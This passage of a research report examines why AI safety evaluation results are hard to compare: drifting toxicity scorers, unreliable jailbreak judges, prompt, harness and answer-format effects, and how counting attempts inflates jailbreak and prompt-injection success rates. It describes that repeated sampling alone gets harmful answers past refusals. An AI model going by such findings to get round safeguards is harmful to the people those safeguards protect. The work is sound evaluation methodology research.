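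The updates also changed the ranking of language models. HELM, a public benchmark from Stanford, used Perspective to score 37 models, each when it was added. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the stored responses in April 2023, when the benchmark was only about six months old. The share of toxic responses changed for 13 models, which altered 24 positions in the ranking. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th to 23rd place because its share fell from 10.7% to 9.0%. Rescoring usually lowered the scores of older models but did not change those of the most recently added ones, so newer models had benefited from a more lenient version of the service.

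Users had little chance of noticing updates to Perspective, because Jigsaw announced some in an online group but warned that it could not announce them all. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) also reports that the service scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit missing from its published documentation. It identifies 241 papers that used or studied Perspective, 61 of which used it to evaluate language models.

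According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective will shut down on December 31, 2026. After that, nobody will be able to score a new model on its scale. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text so that researchers can at least study how it behaved. They warn that OpenAI's moderation service poses the same risk, because users call it by a name ending in "latest" and OpenAI may change the model behind it. By contrast, anyone can still run an old version of COMET.

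### Checking judges against people

Even if researchers apply the same stored copy of a judge to every model, the judge's mistakes can make the resulting rates non-comparable.

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four judges with human labels on 596 responses. One was the HarmBench classifier, and the others were small general models with a short judge prompt. Three people had labelled each response, and the majority decided. The precision, recall and accuracy that Gao reports imply the following counts:

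| judge | harmful responses flagged (of 270) | harmless responses flagged (of 326) | harmful-response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| human majority | 270 | 0 | 45.3% |
| HarmBench classifier | 263 | 52 | 52.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 175 | 41 | 36.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47 | 3 | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16 | 2 | 3.0% |

The classifier caught almost all the harmful responses and flagged one in six of the harmless ones. The general models missed many more harmful responses, and the share of the same responses judged harmful ranged from 3.0% to 52.9% depending on the judge. Gao recommends classifiers for this reason, but the comparison favours them because the general models were small, Gao did not tune their prompt, and the responses came from a set assembled to validate the same classifier. In the test by Wan and colleagues, GPT-4o, a general model given written criteria for harm, agreed best with the human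 labels.

Judges do much worse on harder material. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) reports 6,642 human labels for responses from four open models under five kinds of attack, one of which was a direct request. To save effort, the researchers labelled only responses that an automatic judge had already flagged as harmful. The human labellers considered 1,437 of these, or 22%, harmful.

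The team then tested four other judges on a set of responses, half harmful and half harmless, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The judges' accuracy was often close to 50% and varied with the target model. For direct requests, the HarmBench classifier judged 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's responses correctly and 58% of Gemma-27B's.

These figures are consistent with the classifier's 90% accuracy in Gao's test, because Schwinn and colleagues labelled only flagged responses, which left out the obvious refusals that judges usually get right. Their results describe how well a second judge corrects the first one's mistakes. The team also found requests on which the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong, so a panel of judges would not necessarily solve the problem.

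Writing style alone can affect a judge's accuracy. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) took 100 responses, half of them harmful, and had a language model rewrite them as bullet points, news and stories. Human annotators gave the rewritten versions nearly identical labels to the originals. The HarmBench classifier, however, missed 12% of the harmful originals and 36% of their story versions. The miss rate rose by 20 percentage points for ShieldGemma and 10 for WildGuard, two other safety classifiers. Llama Guard 3 missed slightly fewer harmful responses in story form but flagged more harmless ones. With only 50 harmful responses, the exact size of these effects is uncertain, but they suggest that a model that tends to write narrative prose could look safer than one that writes lists.

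Judges also disagree more about some subjects than others. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) asked six general models to assess requests and responses. All six rated fewer than 10% of the requests about violence and similar dangers as safe. For requests involving automated decisions or advice in regulated fields such as finance, Gemma-3-27B rated 13% as safe and Llama-3.3-70B rated 81% as safe. Claude Haiku 4.5 was unusual in rating most of the responses in that group as unsafe, on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice. More accurate judges would not settle that disagreement, because it is about policy.

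### Why using the same judge is not enough

A short calculation shows how a judge's errors affect a reported rate. Let α be the true rate, the probability that a model's response to a randomly chosen request is harmful by the evaluator's intended definition. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the probability that it flags a harmful response, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the probability that it flags a harmless one.

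Harmful responses make up a share α of the total, and the judge flags a fraction TPR of them. Harmless responses make up the remaining 1 − α, and the judge flags a fraction FPR of those. With one attempt per request, the expected attack success rate is the sum of the two:

$$E[\text{ASR}]=\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

A perfect judge has a TPR of 1 and an FPR of 0, so the expected ASR equals α. Chouldechova and colleagues use the formula to show what can happen when an imperfect judge scores two equally safe models:

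| | model A | model B |
|---|---|---|
| true rate α | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| TPR | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| FPR | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| judge's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| expected ASR | 46% | 60% |

For model A, the expected rate is 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46. For model B, it is 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.60. The judge mislabels 20% of the responses from each model, but it misses harm more often than it raises false alarms for model A, which lowers the rate, and does the reverse for model B, which raises it. Testing more requests would only make the misleading 14-point gap look more certain.

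If the judge had the same TPR and FPR for both models, the expected difference would be

$$E[\text{ASR}_A]-E[\text{ASR}_B]=(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})(\alpha_A-\alpha_B)$$

If the judge made each kind of error equally often on both models, it would rank them correctly as long as it flagged harmful responses more often than harmless ones, although the gap between the models would shrink. For example, if it flagged 76% of harmful responses and 16% of harmless ones, a true difference of 10 points would appear as 6. Comparing the models therefore requires the judge to have the same false positive and false negative rates on both, which using the same judge does not guarantee.

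Real judges do not always meet this condition. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges, one using rules and the other GPT-4, often misread a particular kind of safe response from Claude 2.1 as harmful and rarely made that mistake with other models. The counts published by Wan and colleagues show the effect in full for their two Llama models:

| | Llama-2 | Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|
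| harmful by human label (of 520) | 22 (4.2%) | 26 (5.0%) |
| HarmBench classifier: harmful flagged | 17 | 10 |
| HarmBench classifier: harmless flagged | 6 | 0 |
| HarmBench classifier: ASR | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation: harmful flagged | 7 | 6 |
| OpenAI Moderation: harmless flagged | 11 | 34 |
| OpenAI Moderation: ASR | 3.5% | 7.7% |

The two models hardly differ according to the human labels. The HarmBench classifier makes Llama-3 look safer, mainly because it missed 14 of that model's harmful answers to misinformation requests. OpenAI Moderation evaluates the response without the request. It makes Llama-3 look more dangerous, largely because it flagged 32 of that model's refusals, mostly ones about bombs or other weapons. Only the OpenAI Moderation difference remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.

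An evaluator who knows the error rates for each model can rearrange the formula to recover the true rate:

$$\alpha=\frac{E[\text{ASR}]-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}$$

For both model A and model B, this gives 0.30/0.60 = 0.5. To estimate the error rates, humans must label a sample of each model's responses, including some the judge did not flag.

Gao, and Schwinn and colleagues, use a simpler correction: they multiply the ASR by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that are actually harmful. In one of Schwinn and colleagues' comparisons, this moved Best-of-N, an attack that tries many variations of each request, from the highest success rate to the lowest. But the method corrects only for false alarms, not for harmful responses the judge misses. In Gao's data, it lowers the HarmBench classifier's rate from 52.9% to 44.1%, close to the human figure of 45.3%, but leaves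 Qwen2.5-7B's at 7.9%, because that judge's main error is missing harmful responses. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, jailbreaking studies rarely measure a judge's performance separately for each target model.

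## Prompts, answer formats, generation settings and software

Many of the evaluator's choices can change a model's response before a judge grades it. These choices also affect tests that need no judge because every question has a known answer.

### Three government teams and one maths test

In late 2024, government AI safety institutes in the US, the UK and Singapore each tested Meta's Llama-3.1 405B on GSM8K, a public benchmark of grade-school maths problems. They did so for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which has since taken the longer name used earlier in this report. The benchmark was probably too easy, but that did not matter because the aim was to compare testing methods rather than learn about the model.

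Teams from the US, UK and Singapore each showed the model eight worked examples before each problem and asked it to reason step by step. The US and Singapore teams used the same eight examples. The results still differed by more than five percentage points, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). The teams exchanged code and output logs, read the transcripts together and found that the gap came from differences in how their programs extracted answers and how they limited response length. After the corrections, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the US score of 96.4% and the UK score of 94.8%.

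A tight limit on output length or a strict answer-checking program can cause a correct solution to be scored as wrong. A model that reasons step by step gives its answer last, so the limit can stop it before it answers. A program that expects "18" may reject "18 dollars".

The teams also tested reading comprehension with SQuAD2.0, which includes questions that the given text cannot answer. This time they wrote different prompts on purpose:

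| team | worked examples | step-by-step reasoning | instructions | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | 0 | yes | detailed, tuned to the test | 82.7 |
| Singapore | 4 | no | basic | 77.5 |
| UK | 0 | no | basic | 73.3 |

Debugging could not close this 9.4-point gap, because none of the prompts was a mistake. The US figure is closer to the model's best performance, and the UK figure to what a user might get without much effort. The teams proposed reporting the spread of scores across prompts.

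Only the US team ran a third test, which covered 14 languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the team gave the model reasoning examples in English for every language, so the prompt may account for part of the difference.

### Three small models in 48 configurations

These were tests of ability. *SafetyRepro* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) examined whether similar choices could change the ranking of models on benchmarks related to safety. It tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Qwen-2.5, Mistral and Yi-1.5. It used five benchmarks. TruthfulQA checks whether a model repeats common misconceptions, BBQ and CrowS-Pairs test for social bias, ToxiGen covers implicit hate speech, and XSTest checks whether a model refuses harmless requests because they sound dangerous.

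The team varied four settings:

| setting | options |
|---|---|
| prompt template | the bare question; a line telling the model to be careful and honest; detailed multiple-choice instructions; a request to reason step by step |
| temperature | 0, 0.3 or 0.7 |
| worked examples | 0, 3 or 5 |
| source of the answer | the text that the model writes, or the probability that it assigns to each listed answer |

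When a program compares probabilities, the model generates no text, so temperature has no effect. Four of the benchmarks therefore have 48 configurations each, 36 with written answers and 12 with probabilities. CrowS-Pairs uses only probabilities, so it has 12. Across three models, this gives 612 results.

For each pair of models A and B, the team counted the configurations in which A scored higher (N₊) and those in which B did (N₋). With C as the total number of configurations, the share that goes against the majority is

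$$\rho=\frac{\min(N_+,N_-)}{C}$$

It is 0 if the order of the two models never reverses, and 0.5 if each model ranks higher in half of the configurations. The table shows the least stable pair on each benchmark and how many of the six possible rankings of the three models occurred.

| benchmark | configurations against the majority | rankings that occurred |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 23 of 48 (47.9%) | 5 of 6 |
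| BBQ | 21 of 48 (43.8%) | 4 of 6 |
| ToxiGen | 17 of 48 (35.4%) | 5 of 6 |
| XSTest | 14 of 48 (29.2%) | 6 of 6 |
| CrowS-Pairs | 3 of 12 (25.0%) | 3 of 6 |

On XSTest, an evaluator could produce any ranking of the three models by choosing the configuration. A developer could therefore rank its own model first without changing the model or the test questions.

The scores varied widely. Qwen's score on TruthfulQA ranged from 14.0% to 69.3%, and changing only the source of the answer moved it by as much as 46.8 points. If a buyer required 50% on TruthfulQA, Mistral would pass in 24 of the 48 configurations.

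Some configurations may have broken the test instead of measuring the models differently. The lowest score for all three models on both XSTest and ToxiGen is 50.5%, about what guessing between two answers would give. The complete set of rankings on XSTest also depends on the runs at temperature 0.7, and five rankings remain without them. Li and colleagues could not trace that setting to any benchmark's or testing package's default. Holding one setting constant can also remove the disagreement between rankings. On TruthfulQA, all 12 configurations that used probabilities ranked the models identically.

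The study is also narrow in that it uses small, compressed models, one sample of about 295 questions per benchmark, hand-picked configurations and no jailbreaks. The team also ran larger versions of Qwen and Yi in four configurations. On XSTest, the gap between the highest and lowest scores shrank from 34.6 points to 6.8 for Qwen and from 13.9 to 2.0 for Yi, so the XSTest result may not hold for larger models. On TruthfulQA, the gap grew from 49.4 points to 63.1 for Qwen and from 21.7 to 27.5 for Yi.

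### One model in three testing packages

Language model evaluators can get different scores from different harnesses, just as translation researchers got different BLEU scores from different scripts. Li and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with three widely used harnesses, lm-evaluation-harness, Stanford's HELM and the UK institute's Inspect. All three had the same nominal settings, with temperature zero, no worked examples, 16-bit precision and 300 questions.

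| benchmark | lm-evaluation-harness | HELM | Inspect | range (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 46.0% | 61.7% | 67.7% | 21.7 |
| BBQ | not included | 91.0% | 68.3% | 22.7 |

The main reason is probably that the packages score different things. For TruthfulQA, lm-evaluation-harness calculates the probability the model assigns to the full text of each answer. Inspect labels the answers A, B, C and D and compares the probabilities of the letters. HELM joins the question and the answers into one text and ranks the results by a third rule.

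A small example shows how this can change which answer wins. Suppose a true answer has six tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, and a false answer has three, each with a probability of 0.4. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities:

$$0.5^6\approx0.016,\qquad 0.4^3=0.064$$

A program that compares full texts picks the false answer, largely because that answer is shorter. If the answers are labelled A and B, their length does not enter the calculation, but the model has to match each letter to its answer, which a small model may do badly.

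The packages also format the prompt differently and draw their own 300 questions. Chance differences between samples of this size would typically move the gap between two scores by about four points, so they are unlikely to explain a 22-point gap. Li and colleagues could not calculate how much each remaining difference contributed, because that would have required rewriting the tests inside each package. They also tested only one model this way. Still, a paper that reported the model, benchmark, temperature and number of examples would leave out the choice that probably mattered most here.

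### Multiple choice and open questions

Evaluators can also turn a multiple-choice question into an open one by removing the listed answers. David Gringras tested the effect on five models with 220 questions in both forms, and announced the results on the forum LessWrong in early 2026, in *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*. A program checked the multiple-choice answers against a key, and a language model judged the open ones. The most striking result was on BBQ, where the models gave safe answers 83.0% of the time in multiple-choice form and 99.2% of the time in open form.

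The full paper, Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, has since changed that result. In the October 2026 revision, the multiple-choice figure for BBQ is 94.3%, which reduces the difference from 16.2 points to 4.8. The revision does not explain the change. The other figures are the same in both versions:

| test | multiple choice | open questions | difference (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
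| BBQ, original figures | 83.0% | 99.2% | +16.2 |
| BBQ, revised figures | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| facts about AI (control) | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU, general knowledge (control) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

The sycophancy questions test whether a model agrees with a user's stated opinions, and a higher score means that it resists more often.

Each answer format gives the model a somewhat different task. Many BBQ questions ask about two people in a text that does not contain the answer, and offer options such as "Robert", "Margaret" and "Not answerable". A model that writes freely can point out that the answer isn't in the text, while a list of names may make it more likely to choose one. In a multiple-choice sycophancy question, one option agrees with the user. For MMLU, the list helps because the model only has to recognise the correct answer, not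 recall it.

The answer format can change which model looks safest. In the sycophancy test, GPT-5.2 ranked first on multiple-choice questions with 57.1%, and gained only 2.9 points on open-ended questions. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 32.9 points and ranked first on the open-ended questions with 75.0%. So no fixed correction could convert scores from one format to the other.

The language model judging the open answers may have been too generous, and the two controls don't rule this out. The LessWrong post argues that a generous judge should have raised the control scores too, but one hardly moved and the other fell. However, the control on AI facts has only ten questions, so its one-point change corresponds to a single response out of 100. The judge also had separate instructions for each benchmark and could have been generous on some and strict on others, as Gringras acknowledges in the revision.

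The checks on the judge are also less solid than they first appeared. According to an earlier version of the paper, an expert manually audited 30 open BBQ answers and found no lenient marks. According to the revision, the audit was done by an AI agent running on Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models under test. The post reported 18 tests with no failures, but the revision no longer gives an overall count of passed and failed checks. The evidence that format matters is strongest for sycophancy, where the difference is large, but human graders would need to mark the open answers to establish the exact size of that difference reliably.

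### Extracting the answer

A program that marks multiple-choice tests has to find the chosen letter in the model's response. Gringras nearly published a false result because of an error in this step. In Gringras's comparison of commercial frameworks for building AI agents, CrewAI scored 48 points higher than OpenAI's Agents SDK on the questions about AI facts.

The program had searched for any capital letter standing alone. CrewAI's prompts led the model to reply with a single letter, which the program read correctly. The OpenAI prompts produced replies that averaged 765 characters and often opened with phrases such as "I can determine that", so the program recorded "I" as the chosen option. When Gringras restricted the search to the letters A to E, the gap fell to 15 points.

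In the same comparison, the program also left the answer options out of the BBQ prompts. The models therefore never chose "unknown", which at first made every framework appear to amplify prejudice. Gringras discovered both this error and the faulty letter search by reading the prompts and responses. Repeating the statistical analysis in many different ways had not revealed the faulty letter search, because every repetition used the same wrong answers.

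Even without errors, the rule for extracting the answer from a response affects the score. Llama 4's responses tend to discuss several options before giving the final answer. When Gringras's program took the last valid letter in each response instead of an earlier one, Llama 4's accuracy on a set of BBQ questions rose from 76.7% to 93.0%. The other models' scores hardly changed.

The evaluator must also decide how to handle responses without a readable answer. In one of Gringras's experiments, Gemini 3 Pro gave unreadable responses 1.0% of the time when it answered directly and 3.4% of the time when it worked in a loop with simple tools. The loop lowered the model's safety score by 1.6 points if unreadable responses are counted as unsafe, but raised it by 0.6 points if they are excluded. Both rules are defensible. Counting unreadable responses as unsafe suits someone who needs a working product.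 Excluding them better describes the answers the model did give, though the remaining questions may be easier.

In *SafetyRepro*, prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning made answers harder for the program to extract, and in the worst configuration on ToxiGen it extracted only 48% of them. All six rankings on XSTest still occurred after Li and colleagues removed configurations with many unreadable answers, so extraction failures do not explain their main result.

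### Limits on output and input

Limits on response length affect tests of harmful behaviour as well as tests of maths. In the 2024 paper introducing HarmBench, Mazeika and colleagues reported that changing the number of generated tokens could change an attack's measured success rate by up to 30%. Earlier researchers had not agreed on a number, so their published rates were not comparable. HarmBench set the limit at 512 tokens, by which point the rates had levelled off.

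A short limit on response length can raise or lower the measured attack success rate, depending on the judge. Suppose a model begins with "Sure, here is how", adds a paragraph of background and then declines to give the dangerous details. A judge that checks for refusal phrases will count a success if the limit cuts the response off before the refusal. If the model instead gives the details after a long introduction, a judge that checks for usable instructions will miss them if the limit cuts the response off first.

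A fixed output limit can also disadvantage some models. Some use part of their output allowance to reason before answering, and those that write at length are more likely to run out. Gringras planned to allow 1,024 tokens for direct answers and 2,048 for models working inside other software, but a configuration error set both limits to 1,024. The study excluded 625 empty responses, 519 of which had reached the limit.

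Limits on input length are easier to overlook. The first version of the *SafetyRepro* software cut every prompt to 2,048 tokens by removing the end. In prompts with several worked examples, the end contained the question, so the model sometimes never received it. Li and colleagues corrected this and seven other faults and reran everything. One result changed by 51 points, although the average changes were small. The corrected program removes the start of the prompt instead, so a run labelled "five examples" may contain fewer than five complete ones.

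### Chat templates, precision and API providers

A harness that leaves out the markers of a model's chat template, or uses another model's, gives the model an unfamiliar kind of text, which can affect whether it follows instructions or refuses a request. Small errors may do no harm. The first *SafetyRepro* program could insert the start-of-text marker twice for Mistral and Yi, but Li and colleagues concluded that this lowered the probability of every listed answer by the same factor, so the most probable answer stayed the same.

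The numerical precision of a model's weights affects its benchmark scores, as it does COMET scores. Storing the weights in fewer bits slightly changes the probability of each token, which can change the model's answer when two answers are nearly tied. Li and colleagues used 4-bit weights for their main experiment and repeated 54 of the results with 16-bit weights. The median change was 1.7 points, but in one configuration Yi's score on XSTest fell from 70.5% to 49.8% at the higher precision. The ranking of the three models stayed the same in 17 of 18 comparisons, so precision affected rankings less than the other settings, at least in this small sample.

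Evaluators who use a model through a company's API do not control its precision or hardware, and for some models, such as GPT-5.2, they cannot set the temperature. Companies that offer the same model may also run it under different conditions. When Gringras tested Gemini 3 Pro through three services, 3.0% of the multiple-choice responses from OpenRouter, which resells access to many companies' models, were unreadable, compared with 0.6% from each of Google's two services. The services may have handled different mixes of questions, so this does not prove that OpenRouter caused the failures.

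An evaluator may even test the wrong model. The LessWrong post gave Gemini 3 Pro the worst sycophancy result of six models, with only 6.0% of its answers resisting the user's opinion. Gringras later found that all 2,000 Gemini responses in that test had come from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Removing them raised the average from 29.2% for all six models to 33.8% for the remaining five. The test questions and scoring rules were correct, and the mistake was visible only in the record of which model had served each request.

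### System prompts and scaffolds

Many products run the model inside a scaffold, which is software that calls the model several times, gives it tools or has a second copy check the answer. Gringras set out to study scaffolds and found the effect of answer format along the way. Gringras preregistered the scaffold study, publishing the hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting the data. The scaffold analysis covers 60,112 responses from six models on tests of bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and refusal. The format study was exploratory, although Gringras fixed its design in advance.

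Two of the scaffolds, a loop with simple tools and a critic that reviews the first answer, each lowered the average safety score by only 0.8 points. A scaffold called map-reduce lowered it by 7.3. It asks the model to split a question into smaller ones, answers each in a separate call, and then combines the results in a final call. The effect depended on the model:

| model | safe answers, direct | safe answers, map-reduce | change (pp) |
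|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | 69.7% | −15.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | 66.5% | −6.9 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | 66.8% | −6.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | 55.1% | −15.1 |
| Llama 4 | 67.0% | 67.9% | +0.9 |

Llama 4 moves from last place to second, and the gap between it and Claude Opus 4.6 shrinks from 18 points to about two. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 89.6% directly, but this average is not comparable with the others because it leaves out sycophancy, the hardest of the four tests.

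An average over models can also hide large effects. Map-reduce changed the average sycophancy score by only 0.4 points, but Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from 49.0% to 32.2% and Llama 4's rose from 11.0% to 29.8%.

Part of the loss probably comes from the answer format. At most 4% of the separate calls contained any of the multiple-choice options. The final call had the options but also had to use partial answers produced without them. In the LessWrong post, Gringras reported that passing the options to every call recovered 40% to 89% of the loss, depending on the model, and concluded that the scaffold result was due to format. The revised paper draws a more cautious conclusion. The separate comparison of formats had always sent the whole question to every call, so it could not show what happens when a scaffold removes part of it.

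The wording of a scaffold's instructions can matter more than the number of calls. Gringras compared direct answers with three chains that each made four calls and differed only in their instructions. Neutral instructions barely changed most models' BBQ scores. Instructions to check rigorously for bias lowered the scores of all six models, by 2.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 22.0 points for Mistral Large 2. The models became too reluctant to name anyone. On questions where the text contained the answer, they chose "unknown" 31.6% of the time, compared with 9.4% when they answered directly. A similar instruction to check for misconceptions raised every model's TruthfulQA score. An evaluator who adds a safety reminder to a system prompt or scaffold may therefore improve one safety score and worsen another.

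System prompts can also interfere with a scaffold. Most APIs provide one place for standing instructions, and both the benchmark and the scaffold may need it. When Gringras put a benchmark's restrictive answer instructions into the system prompt of a scaffold called Recursive Language Model, GPT-5.2 stopped using the scaffold's functions in all ten cases tested. A score from such a run would be attributed to the scaffold even though the model had worked without it.

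Scaffolds with the same name can also differ. LangChain, a popular toolkit, has its own map-reduce chain, in which every call includes the original question. On the same 50 BBQ questions with DeepSeek V3.2, LangChain's version lowered accuracy by 4 points and Gringras's by 28. Fifty questions are too few for a precise estimate, but anyone comparing safety scores from two "map-reduce" systems needs to know what text each call received.

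## One name for different quantities: how attempts are counted

Two teams can use the same requests, model, settings and judge, make no mistakes, and still publish attack success rates tens of percentage points apart, only because one team allows a single attempt per request and the other allows fifty. The first rate is the share of requests for which a single attempt succeeds, and the second is the share for which at least one of up to fifty attempts does.

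### What a success rate estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues treat a published ASR as an estimate of an underlying probability. Four things define that probability: the criterion for success, the population the test requests come from, the conditions the attacker works under, and the rule for combining several attempts at one request into a single verdict. Using a different rule for combining attempts therefore changes the probability itself, unlike the judge errors described earlier, which distort its measurement.

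They compare this to a clinical trial. Suppose 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, compared with 40% on the standard one. Chance aside, patients survive longer on the new treatment. But if the researchers had counted survivors after two years for the new treatment and after three for the standard one, the comparison would be unfair, because some patients who are alive after two years die in the third. Enrolling more patients would make both figures more precise but no more comparable. In a jailbreak study, the number of attempts corresponds to the number of years, and allowing more attempts can raise the share of requests with at least one success but cannot lower it.

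The choice of requests can cause the same problem. Studies often report that a model is more vulnerable on one subject, such as adult content, than on another, such as crime. Chouldechova and colleagues object that researchers have not matched the requests for difficulty, so the gap may reflect how hard the requests were rather than their subject. The comparison would make sense if both sets of requests were samples of what real users ask.

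### From one attempt to many

The one-shot rate is the share of requests on which a single attempt succeeds. The best-of-K rate is the share on which at least one of K attempts succeeds. If every attempt at a request has the same probability p of success, independent of the other attempts, all K fail with probability (1 − p)^K. The probability of at least one success is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^K$$

For p = 0.01, this gives 1% for one attempt, about 60% for 90 attempts and 98% for 392.

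p usually differs between requests in a benchmark. Suppose model A has p = 0.2 on every request, while model B has p = 0.4 on half the requests and 0 on the rest.

| what counts as success | model A | model B |
|---|---|---|
| a single attempt succeeds | 20% | 20% |
| at least one of 2 succeeds | 36% | 32% |
| at least one of 10 succeeds | 89% | 50% |
| both of 2 succeed | 4% | 8% |

Model A's best-of-10 rate is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. Model B's rate is 1 − 0.6^10, or about 99%, on half of the requests and zero on the rest, so its overall rate is about 50%. The models are equally likely to give a harmful answer on the first attempt, but model A is much more likely to give one within ten attempts.

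The last row follows a rule from *The Great Pretender* (2026), which measures how reliable an attack is by counting a request only if every attempt succeeds. This rate, also called attack success rate, falls as K grows, and it makes model B look worse.

More specific names are also used inconsistently. In Chu and colleagues' large comparison of attacks, "Top-1" means that at least one of the attempts at a request succeeded. In the paper that introduced the GPTFuzzer attack, it means the success rate of the single best prompt template across all requests. If one template works on half of the requests and another works on the other half, the ASR is 100% by Chu and colleagues' definition and 50% by the GPTFuzzer paper's. Some studies also choose the best template using the test requests, which makes the reported rate too optimistic for new requests.

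### Why the average is not enough

The formula cannot convert an average one-shot rate into a best-of-K rate when some requests are harder than others. The probability of at least one success rises steeply with p and then levels off, so applying the formula to an average p overstates the best-of-K rate.

Published results on prompt injection show how large the error can be. In these attacks, someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and those for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 come from Anthropic's July 2026 report. The figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet come from *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a January 2025 article by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

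| model | K | one attempt | at least one of K | formula applied to the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 4.7% | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 4.7% | 63% | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 | 3.1% | 20.0% | 38% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25 | 57% | 80% | nearly 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 (coding) | 200 | 0.56% | 32.5% | 67% |

The formula overestimates every time, probably because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. Repeated attempts may also resemble one another too closely to be independent.

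The last row gives two results from the same test. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. Only 0.56% of the attempts succeeded, but the attacker succeeded at least once in 13 of the 40 scenarios.

Comparing rates with different values of K can reverse a conclusion. On the benchmark that Anthropic used for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 does better than Sol when both face the same number of attempts. With one attempt, the success rate was 0.5% against Opus 4.8 and 3.1% against Sol. With 15 attempts, it was 5.5% against Opus 4.8 and 20.0% against Sol. Comparing Sol's one-attempt rate of 3.1% with Opus 4.8's 15-attempt rate of 5.5% would make Sol look more robust.

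Unequal attempt counts don't invalidate a comparison if they favor the opposite conclusion. Anthropic points out that a single attempt against Sol succeeded more often than fifteen attempts against Claude Opus 5, where the rate was 2.0%. Giving Sol's attacker more attempts could only have widened that gap.

### A published comparison of 89% and 31%

Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a 2023 comparison by Huang and colleagues. On Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat, Huang and colleagues reported an ASR of 89% for their own method, Generation Exploitation, and 31% for an established one, GCG. They used the same judge for both methods but counted differently.

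Generation Exploitation was tested with 392 responses to each request, eight under each of 49 generation settings, while GCG was tested with one. For Generation Exploitation, a scoring model picked the most promising response, and the judge decided whether that response was a success. Generation Exploitation's 89% is therefore close to a best-of-392 rate, while GCG's 31% is a one-shot rate. An attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt would succeed at least once in 392 independent attempts about 98% of the time.

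We can't tell from these two numbers which method was better. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer test that would give GCG 392 attempts too, drawn from the 500 versions of each request that it generates as it runs.

They then tested whether the generation settings themselves had made the model more vulnerable, collecting 49 responses to each of 100 requests under every setting. For Llama 2 13B Chat, the best-of-49 rate rose with temperature, but the one-shot rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures. At higher temperatures, many requests became less likely to succeed on a given attempt, but fewer had almost no chance of succeeding. The average hardly changed while the spread across requests did, much as in the example of models A and B. Most of the apparent effect of the settings came from combining varied responses with many attempts. For the smaller 7B chat model,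 the one-shot rate also rose noticeably with temperature.

### Asking the same question again

If attacks get many attempts, the unmodified request should get as many. Chu and colleagues compared 17 attack methods on eight models. They allowed about 50 attempts per request for the attacks but only one for the unmodified requests. For Llama 2 7B Chat, the baseline success rate with that one attempt was 31%.

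Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 requests to that model 50 times each, without any attack, at the unusually high temperature of 2.0. For 83% of the requests, the judge marked at least one response harmful. Chu and colleagues had reported success rates of 88% for the best attack and less than 60% for most others. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are not strictly comparable, and some of the 160 requests were not harmful. Even so, plain repetition may explain much of the success that researchers had credited to sophisticated attacks.

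Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran a similar test at a temperature of 0.8, the default in Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. They sent 50 unmodified harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat. With one response per request, none of their three judges counted any success. With 100 responses per request, the results depended heavily on the judge:

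| judge | requests with at least one success in 100 |
|---|---|
| keyword matching | 100% |
| trained classifier | 80% |
| Qwen3 with written criteria | 50% |
| informal check by a researcher | about 42% |

Some responses that passed keyword matching were incoherent text containing words from the request. But the informal check suggests that repeated attempts also produced harmful answers, which a tester who stopped after one refusal would have missed.

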